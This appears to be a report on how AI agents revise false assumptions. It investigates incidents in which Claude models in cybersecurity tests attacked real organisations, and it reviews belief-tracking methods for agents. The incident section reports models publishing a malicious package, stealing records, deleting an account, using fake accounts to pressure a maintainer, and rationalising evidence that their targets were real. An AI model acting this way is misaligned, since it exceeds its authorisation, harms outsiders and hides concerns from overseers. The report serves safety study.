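GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. It was also far ahead when each model played alone, so its success may come from running a business well rather than from understanding its opponents. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its income to competition, about 12%, but four games are too few to attribute this to better predictions.

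If an agent cuts its price after a rival breaks an agreement, that doesn't show it has stopped trusting the rival, since it may have cut the price simply because its sales fell. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having each agent forecast its rivals' prices every day and checking whether its forecasts improve after a broken promise.

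## Four investigated incidents of false assumptions in cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that four of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Each model had relied on a false assumption about where it was or what it was allowed to attack. Anthropic had complete records of the runs and could restart the models from chosen points with altered evidence, which is rarely possible after a long run has gone wrong. The restarts suggest that a model's statements about its situation predicted its actions poorly.

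### How the models reached real systems

All four models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information called the flag. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

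| Model | What happened | What the model took as settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database. | The internet it had reached was simulated. |
| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere and broke into another organisation's system. | The internet was a replica, and nearby systems were other contestants' targets. |
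| Claude Opus 4.7 | It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. | The real company was part of the exercise. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up but couldn't, and entered an outside organisation's machine. | The machine was part of the exercise. |

The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. Each run had roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case that was as severe.

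### From a false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, argued that the models had attacked real systems because they falsely believed those systems were part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves do not act as their developers intended. But it acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of good behaviour.

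This explanation has some merit. Cybersecurity tests often include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is only weak evidence that a model has left the test. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue it finds is twice as likely on the real internet. It should still consider a simulation more likely after six independent clues, but after a seventh it should put the probability that it is on the real internet at 56%. The model can therefore reasonably dismiss the first few clues, but not hundreds of them, unless it thinks a replica of the internet would produce each of them just as often.

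On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July claims and identified two problems in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Of the four steps, biased reasoning interferes mainly with revising a belief. A reckless agent may keep its plan even after admitting that the belief could be wrong.

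Anthropic withdrew its claims that the models believed they were in a simulation. Its evidence was that the models regularly said so in their chains of thought, and it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. A chain of thought can leave out what drives an action or contain an excuse for it.

For the second investigation, Anthropic's researchers stopped the recorded runs at many points and asked the models questions. They also used resampling, or restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, often with the text altered, to see what changes its behaviour. Language models graded most of the answers and actions, and the researchers could not check all the grades. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

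### Claude Mythos 5 explains the evidence away

Mythos 5 considered the correct explanation early in its run. At action 81 of about 1,880, it wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups. It next reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then rejected the correct explanation. According to Anthropic's July account, it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them.

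Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet, so this was not misspecification. But it never tested that possibility systematically. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate instances of the model each tool output on its own. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and ignored the question of whether the systems were real in 27%. Three cases would be 0.2% of the whole run, so these percentages presumably come from a subset of its actions.

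The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model often had no reason to raise it. They also saw the outputs without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. A careful reasoner who had read that statement would also have judged fewer outputs to be real. Still, in the actions where the model took a position, it chose "simulated" about 70 times as often as "real", which is hard to explain by the prompt alone.

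The model's answers also changed as the run went on. When the researchers stopped the run just after Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By about action 250, the rate had fallen to 15%. It fell almost to zero after the first compaction and was still there when the model published the package. After the second compaction, the rate jumped to about 40%, apparently because the model now had a new summary of the same events.

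Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this a sign that the model held back its concerns when communicating with people. The model may also have taken the offer of privacy as a hint that there was something to confess. In either case, its stated confidence depended on more than the evidence.

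In some replays, the researchers asked the model why it was continuing after admitting a chance of harm. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when challenged, without any new evidence. Even the lower estimate was a good reason to check, because a mistake would harm other people.

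### Stronger evidence changes the words but not the actions

Anthropic next tested whether the model's actions depended on its belief. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 at two points before it published anything and altered the preceding text to make the internet look more real or more artificial. At action 67, the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% with the more realistic text, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays regardless of which text it had read. At action 58, where it was still exploring, it acted outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of replays in every condition, and the added evidence had no significant effect.

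The 88% is the share of replays in which the model mentioned the possibility. The model may have considered it unlikely even when it mentioned it. One explanation of the results is that the model's professed belief made little difference to its plan. Another is that the belief mattered, but the model would stop only when it was almost certain that the target was real, which would still be reckless.

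Another experiment suggests that the belief had some effect. The researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Mythos 5 therefore noticed contrary evidence at least once but did not revise its belief. In the replays with stronger cues, it often said that the target might be real but did not change its plan. Only an unambiguous statement reliably made it abandon its original route, and such statements are rare in real environments.

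### The effect of the agent's own recent actions

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already been continuing. To test this, researchers restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems explicitly named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% when two did, and 40% when three did.

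Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. It resembles self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes lead to more. Reasoning models largely avoided self-conditioning in the running-total experiment, but the incidents give reason to doubt that reasoning has solved the problem in long tasks.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model's own actions. An instruction may lose influence because other text follows it. The edited history may also show an agent that has already ignored the reminder for three turns, which makes the rule seem unimportant. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing three harmless turns after the reminder and comparing the results.

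The editing raises a problem that applies to all the replays. They begin in the middle of a run, after the model has already made questionable choices, so their results partly reflect that history. They are good evidence of what could still have stopped the model at that point, but weaker evidence of how often a new run would go the same way.

### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs in Mythos 5's activations that it was less sure than it claimed. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, translates an activation into a paragraph of ordinary text.

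When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens detected raised signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text, although the model had written no such words. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model called the environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that it was real.

Anthropic regards these readings as weak evidence of unspoken doubt. The T-lens difference is small, and an NLA can invent things. The readings also don't show that the signals influenced the model's decisions.

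Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 was making excuses. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the NLA repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have been describing that text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

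### A model that tested its assumption

The internal research model did much more to question its assumption. After it lost its target and reached the internet, it used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real, and ran experiments to find out. The results were mixed. For example, it found genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed to come back too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

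Anthropic repeated its comparison using the evidence from this period. Separate instances classified 66% of the evidence as signs of a real system. The original model classified 31% as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because this model was actively considering whether the system was real. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays, so the error was not a chance result.

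This model treated its assumption as possibly false and looked for evidence against it. It failed at the third step, revising the belief. Its experiments could have corrected the mistake, but the model required stronger evidence to conclude that the internet was real than to conclude that it was simulated.

Hundreds of actions later, after it had broken into another organisation's system, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely related, it might have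 continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

The evidence still affected this model's behavior. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. This suggests that the model could change its plan once it accepted that the situation was real, and that the difficult part was getting it to accept this.

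Pressure to finish the task seems to have contributed to the bias. In one experiment, the researchers replayed the period of deliberation and gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted this correctly and left the real systems alone, but then always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. In another experiment, they changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then always abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the researchers restarted it from the later period of deliberation, it abandoned the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

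The behaviour of the early version of Opus 4.6 provides some support for this explanation. The model correctly recognised that it could no longer complete its task and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and went on to look for the flag elsewhere. An agent that can neither complete its task nor stop has to reinterpret the task, and a false interpretation may be the only one that lets it continue.

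When questioned afterwards, the internal research model admitted bias much more readily than Mythos 5. It conceded the point at least partly in every answer and fully in 60%. In 28% it also changed its conclusion and said the environment was real. However, the question was worded as an accusation that the model had explained away inconvenient results, and an overly agreeable model would accept this whether or not it was true. The answers in which the model changed its conclusion are better evidence that it could have interpreted the results correctly.

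### Permission as the hidden assumption

Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. It had spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target when it found a company with almost the same name, and it soon referred in its reasoning to a real website and real users. When the researchers asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. Its usual explanation was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company.

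Anthropic's resampling results show which assumption the attack depended on:

| Change to the transcript | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with more than reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

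The registration record made the company look more real, which had no clear effect because the model already thought it was real. The two messages about permission greatly reduced the model's activity or stopped it. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption in an organisation's plan important if its failure would change the plan. By that definition, only the assumption of permission was important here. Someone who read the run only for signs that the model knew its target was real would have missed that assumption.

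Opus 4.7 failed at the first step. It questioned its permission or the system's ownership in only 1.5% of replays. Once it received direct evidence that it lacked permission, it usually noticed the evidence, accepted it and changed its plan. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the permission did not extend that far.

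When asked to divide its probability among three explanations, the model gave on average 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The last explanation was correct, but the model almost never raised it without being asked.

The early version of Opus 4.6 also failed mainly at the first step. It described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and never questioned whether it had permission to attack them. In about 1% of the passages, all close together, it noticed that a machine might belong to somebody unrelated, but it did not pursue this. Anthropic has analysed this incident only briefly, and this early checkpoint's training differed considerably from that of later models.

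### Scores for later models

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated tests that recreate parts of the incidents. One set of 12 scenarios measures biased reasoning. Each model ran every scenario five times, and a model grader scored the bias from 1 (best) to 10. In a separate capture-the-flag test, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

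| Model | Median bias score | Mean bias score | Runs with severe harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | about 4.6 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | about 4.6 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have the lowest bias scores of the 11 models tested. Anthropic concludes that its training has progressively reduced biased reasoning, although Mythos 5 scored worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. The way Anthropic selected the scenarios may also have lowered the newest models' scores. It chose scenarios that elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other production models, and models not used in the selection would tend to do better on them for that reason alone.

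Mythos 5 was far more likely than any other model to cause severe harm, but its bias score was slightly better than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had a much lower bias score than Opus 4.7 but did more harm. Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain which models act harmfully. Recklessness, skill at finding unusual routes and the differences between the two tests may all contribute.

The capture-the-flag test has another weakness. Anthropic was simulating everything, and in every run with severe harm, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake, so it hadn't necessarily reasoned badly. Anthropic still considers such conduct worrying because a model may be unable to reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

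Training may have made this mistake more likely. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation is usually right during training, and it may carry that assumption into situations where it is false. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless, dishonest or destructive action by saying that the environment was simulated. This became rarer during training, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic has not found a single cause of the bias.

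Later tests point to further improvement. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes an Anthropic test called Siren, in which Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios and the four newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%. But the newest models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test (43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% to 36% for the two older models). Anthropic's researchers don't know whether this suspicion or the training made the newest models more careful.

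### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic investigated its own models, chose the experiments and has published only the Mythos 5 transcript. Its second account has some credibility because it is considerably more critical of the models than the first and describes a decision about Mythos 5's training as a mistake. But outsiders cannot check most of the results.

The closest independent evidence concerns a different incident. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately left the model's internet access on. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

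Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this incident for AISI using simulated versions of the test. They found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's second account over its first, because a false belief alone would not explain why a model takes an action that it says would harm somebody.

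The two investigations got different results from clear statements. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI edited the model's compaction summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. In Anthropic's experiment, a similarly clear statement stopped the original plan. One possible reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, where the reminder about scope also worked best, while AISI put its statement in a summary of past events. The two incidents also involved different plans and victims.

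Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested.

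Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the original four incidents. METR can examine the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and can be extended. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation. By late November 2026, METR appears to have published no findings on the four incidents.

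## Trials of methods that make agents check and revise

In Anthropic's replays, a clear message could stop a harmful plan, but someone had to know which assumption the message should contradict. Researchers have tested several methods meant to make an agent find its own doubtful beliefs. Some record how sure the agent is, some make it check facts before acting, and some make it review its own conclusions. Many raise success rates, but in most of the trials the designers had listed in advance the kinds of facts that would be uncertain.

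### Recording how sure the agent is

An agent with a record of its uncertainty can more easily treat an assumption as possibly false, which is the first of the four steps. Chattopadhayay and Halder designed the Belief-State Engine, which records exact probabilities. After each observation, a separate program updates these probabilities using the belief-state formula from planning theory. The language model receives only the probabilities, not the history, and chooses an action.

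The engine was tested with GPT-4o on the tiger problem, in which an agent can listen before it opens one of two doors. One comparison agent saw only the latest sound, and another kept a prose description of its belief. Both opened a door immediately in every episode and chose correctly in 32 of 40. With the engine, the model listened an average of 1.45 times before opening a door and chose correctly in 38 of 40.

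The size of this advantage is uncertain. In a separate run of 25 episodes with the same prompt and settings, the agent with the engine succeeded only 84% of the time. In a larger task, probing a simulated network of six computers for weaknesses, the rewards varied too much to rank the three agents. The paper's abstract describes comparisons with six alternatives, but Chattopadhayay and Halder had the resources to run only two.

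Outside such small problems, designers rarely have a probability for every possible state. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses verbal labels instead. One language model writes short claims about the world and marks each with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". Another model uses these claims, the goal and the latest observation to choose actions. Reinforcement learning trains the two models together.

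Across three kinds of text adventure game, a model with 3 billion parameters had an average success rate of 72.8% with Agent-BRACE, compared with 58.3% when it was trained to choose actions directly. For a newer model with 4 billion parameters, the rate rose from 74.0% to 79.3%. The labels also became more accurate during a game, with their Brier score, a measure of error in stated probabilities, falling from 0.40 to 0.28.

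An agent that keeps its beliefs as text can lose details each time it rewrites them. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the beliefs as numbers that the language model reads directly. One part holds evidence that matters whichever hypothesis is true, and eight others hold competing hypotheses. If an agent is looking for a laptop, one hypothesis might place it on the bed and another in a drawer. Before each update, LAMB uses every hypothesis to predict the result of the agent's last action and gives a positive signal to those that predicted it better than average. The language model receives the hypotheses separately because an average of "bed" and "drawer" would describe neither place.

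LAMB completed 92.5% of 200 household tasks in ALFWorld within 30 actions, compared with 86.0% without the competing hypotheses. It never repeated an action that had just failed, whereas such retries made up 20% of the actions taken by PABU, which keeps a written summary. But Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.5% of the tasks using only its full history, without special training. Because LAMB used a model with 8 billion parameters, its results are better evidence of how much the method can help a small model than of whether a strong model needs it. People also can't read LAMB's hypotheses, unlike Agent-BRACE's claims.

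### An update cycle in Progression of States

The explicit record of the world proposed by Luo and colleagues is part of a larger method called Progression of States, which also helps with noticing, revising and changing the plan. Besides facts, the record lists what the agent still needs to learn and what it still needs to do. In one of their examples, an agent has to find out why requests to an inventory service are slow. A cycle works as follows:

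1. The record notes that the slow requests coincide with heavy garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. The open question is whether the delay comes from waiting for a database or from processing inside the inventory program.
2. The agent chooses an action that addresses this question, such as a search of the logs, and reads the result.
3. The agent drafts an update to the record. A separate call to the same language model, the "Belief Sentinel", looks for contradictions within the draft and between the draft and the evidence. The agent corrects the draft and saves it.
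4. The harness calculates a health score to determine whether the agent is stuck.

The health score is

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

where P is the share of questions or tasks open eight steps ago that have stayed open since, S is the share of those steps without progress, and R measures how often the same beliefs recur. The method treats the agent as stuck when H is 0.25 or lower. If nothing has been resolved (P = 1), six unproductive steps out of eight are enough.

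In the inventory example, this happened at step 22. The harness prompted the agent not to repeat the same fruitless action and to look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more unproductive actions, the agent examined processor activity, became more confident that the delay was inside the program, and submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the new evidence did not by itself determine the type of fault.

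The method had the highest overall score in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models on four sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 88.8% of tasks with the method, 16 points more than with the best alternative, but GLM-5.3 gained only two tasks out of 134 because it already completed nearly all of them. On 103 computer failures like the one in the example, every model scored 9 to 11 points higher than with the best alternative. This advantage came from identifying the type of fault, although for each model at least one alternative found the faulty component more often.

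On LOCA-Bench, a set of 525 tasks such as arranging exams and updating stock records, writing beliefs down gave almost no benefit until the sentinel compared them with the evidence. Without this audit, the three models completed 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 43.6%, 69.7% and 62.9% when they had only their full history.

The health score detects an agent that is not making progress, but it can miss one that is moving toward a wrong answer. In diagnosis tasks, any large enough change in confidence counts as progress, so an agent that grows steadily more confident in a wrong diagnosis can have a good score.

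### Checking before commitment

A plan often depends on facts that the agent has only predicted. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) keeps these separate from facts the agent has verified. For example, a household robot might have to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. A language model writes several plans and lists what each one requires, such as the apple being on the table. When the agent doesn't know whether a requirement holds, a second model predicts whether it does and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

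If the prediction is close to 50% or very uncertain, the robot checks the fact and stores the result as verified. Otherwise it stores the prediction in a separate list and discards any plan that conflicts with it. It commits to a plan only if verified facts, or facts that follow from them, cover every requirement listed for that plan. It never uses predictions to make other predictions. This would help prevent the kind of loop in which the Pokémon agent's false belief about the tea kept returning through its notes.

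Under the guarantee Qu proves for this procedure, a plan that relies on ten checks, each wrong at most 1% of the time, is feasible with at least 90% probability, however poor the predictions were. But a confident wrong prediction can still make the robot discard the best plan. In the published algorithm, the robot also never checks a fact after predicting it, so it rejects any plan that needs a predicted fact unless verified facts imply that fact.

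In ALFWorld, the method's average success rate was 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier method, a difference of less than one task out of 134. The method started at 88% and reached 98.7% only after learning from its failures over several rounds. Comparing the method with and without its final verification is more informative. Without it, the failure rate rose from about 2% to 9%, and the agent had to replan six times instead of three.

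Hybrid World-Model Planning, from *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, helps an agent notice an error before it acts. A small neural network learns from recorded examples what each action does. The language model chooses an action and predicts its result, and the harness compares this prediction with the network's. Suppose the language model predicts that steps A and B of a workflow will change, and the network predicts that B and C will. The predictions share one of the three steps, so the agreement score is 1/3. If the score is low, the language model has to reconsider.

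The published formula compares only which steps will change, so if the language model predicts that a step will succeed and the network predicts that it will fail, the two predictions count as agreeing. A separate estimate of the action's risk may catch some of these cases.

The hybrid method succeeded in 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that could only replan and 76.6% for the best other hybrid. However, the large-scale tests used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, including how often the model corrects itself after a warning. The result therefore depends on that imitation and is weak evidence about how other models would respond, especially since Mythos 5 often continued after admitting that its target might be real.

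### Self-review and outside review

The Belief Sentinel is a language model that reviews work from the same model, and early results on self-review were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models asked to review their reasoning without outside information often failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Some earlier successes depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

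Later results suggest that self-review works better when the reviewer has something definite to compare the work with. Bohnet and colleagues' self-critique improved plans most when the prompt included the rules and an instruction to check each action against them. The sentinel similarly has the latest observations to compare with. Removing it lowered scores by up to 15 points in ALFWorld, where an observation can plainly contradict the record. The drop was less than one point on ClinDiag, a set of 604 medical cases, where a test result rarely contradicts a wrong interpretation so directly.

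A reviewer may also do better if it hasn't read the reasoning that led to the mistake. The critic in the Pokémon run, which read the same context as the player, was a weak safeguard. Separate instances of Mythos 5 recognised signs of the real internet far more often than the original run did. But Anthropic had asked them directly whether the systems were real, and in ordinary work a reviewer would have to think of that question itself.

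A fresh copy of a model also has the same gaps in knowledge as the original. For example, the shopkeeping agent and its chief executive both accepted an illegal contract for onions until an employee corrected them. To catch that kind of mistake, the reviewer needs another source of information, such as a legal database or a person who knows the law.

### Training agents to revise

Training may make revision more reliable without a separate reviewer. Small models revised their beliefs much more reliably after reinforcement learning on BeliefTrack. A program supplies the correct answers in BeliefTrack, but most real tasks have no such source of answers.

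Agent-BRACE provides some evidence that training on one kind of task helps with others. Its models were trained only on quests of up to 15 turns, but the tests allowed 100 turns and included two other kinds of game. In treasure hunts, the smaller model succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% after ordinary training, and the larger model succeeded 81.0% of the time, up from 72.5%. In cooking games, the smaller model gained 7 points but the larger one lost 6.5.

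Ding and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. In their ALFWorld comparison, Agent-BRACE completed 30.5% of tasks within 30 actions, while an ordinary model trained on full histories completed 62.5%. Singh and colleagues report a small gain in ALFWorld from their own tests. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to want an independent comparison before relying on either result.

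Both methods also use facts from the simulator during training. LAMB learns to predict the simulator's hidden facts, and Agent-BRACE receives a reward when its claims match the true state. An agent repairing a company's software could learn this way in a simulated system, but it might also learn the simulator's assumptions.

### What the extra doubt costs

An agent that questions everything may be slow or overly cautious. The table lists some measured drawbacks, each as an average per task or episode.

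| Method and test | Compared with | Cost without the method | Cost with the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief-State Engine, tiger problem | Model that sees only the latest observation | 459 tokens | 1,270 tokens |
| Belief-State Engine, simulated network | Model that sees only the latest observation | 16,680 tokens | 23,010 tokens |
| Agent-BRACE, larger model, three games | Same model trained to act directly | 29.8 steps | 35.0 steps |
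| Progression of States, Qwen3.7-Plus, computer failures | Same model with its full history | 356,000 tokens | 1,800,000 tokens |
| LAMB, ALFWorld | PABU | 13.2 steps, 42 seconds | 13.9 steps, 19 seconds |

Progression of States uses about five times as many tokens as the plain agent. Keeping the record uses 39% of those tokens, and the sentinel uses 46%. The part of the system that chooses actions uses 21% fewer tokens than before because it no longer reads the whole history. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 24.3% to 38.8%, which may well be worth the extra tokens when a failure is expensive. But Luo and colleagues did not test the simplest use of the same token budget, which is to run the plain agent five times and take the most common answer.

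LAMB avoids most of this overhead by updating numbers instead of writing text. Qu reports how often the agent replanned but not how many facts it checked, although reducing the number of checks is the method's main purpose.

Token counts don't show whether an agent has become too cautious. In the tests of Progression of States, every method had the same limit on actions, so wasting actions on unnecessary checks should have reduced the number of tasks completed. The agent using Progression of States completed more. The clearest evidence against extra doubt comes from Agent-BRACE's larger model in cooking games, which took 44.6 steps on average, compared with 31.9 for the model trained to act directly, and succeeded less often.

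Checking can also lead an agent to give up a correct belief. In AdaPlanBench, for example, models that improved a plan often broke a constraint they had previously satisfied. A success rate includes this harm but doesn't show how often it happens, so tests of a reviewer should include work that is already correct and count how often the agent changes it.

The methods also use fairly crude rules to decide when to check. Qu uses the same confidence thresholds for every fact, whether a mistake would waste one step or ruin the task. As Qu suggests, a better method would learn thresholds that adapt to the situation.

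### Assumptions that the designers did not foresee

None of these methods has been shown to handle an assumption of a kind its designers did not consider. The Belief-State Engine needs a complete list of states and correct probabilities for moving between them, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that its guarantees fail without these. The engine raises a warning if an observation is impossible under its model. But the ferry driver who knew of only two boats would never have received this warning, because either boat can have room or be full. If the engine hides the history as designed, the language model also can't search it for the pattern that the list of states leaves out.

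LAMB has a similar weakness. Its signal depends on how well each hypothesis predicted an event compared with the others. Two hypotheses that gave the event probabilities of 60% and 30% receive the same signals as two that gave it 0.6% and 0.3%. The second pair did badly, but the comparison cancels this out, as it does in Berk's theorem. The network can change its hypotheses during updates, but this signal doesn't indicate when all of them are failing.

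Qu's guarantee assumes that the verifier approves only feasible plans, which requires a complete list of preconditions. A language model writes that list. If it lists fuel and an open bridge but omits the bridge's weight limit, the agent will verify both listed facts and drive a heavy lorry onto the bridge. McCarthy's qualification problem remains, although a language model with broad knowledge may write a better list than a programmer would.

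Methods that let a language model write the beliefs in ordinary language are more promising because the model can add something new. Singh and colleagues normally give their model fixed topics, such as the agent's location and possessions, but removing these topics reduced performance only slightly. The HUME robot planner also tests what its language model proposes, but it looks only for gaps in the robot's knowledge, not errors.

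ClinDiag comes closest to a test of unforeseen possibilities, because the agent has to think of the diagnosis itself. Half of its 604 cases involve rare diseases. On those cases, Progression of States beat the best alternative by 1.3 points with Qwen3.7-Plus and 5.6 points with GLM-5.3. With Kimi-K3, the two methods tied. Luo and colleagues found that in many wrong diagnoses, the agent had received the right information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. An agent can keep a consistent record of the evidence and still miss a disease that it doesn't know or doesn't think of.

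A more direct test would change something that neither the agent's instructions nor the method's list of uncertain facts mentions. In ALFWorld, for example, researchers could make a fridge heat food or swap the labels on two containers, and then count how many actions the agent takes before it suspects the fridge or the label instead of its own last action. Running the same tasks unchanged would show how often the method makes the agent suspect a working fridge.
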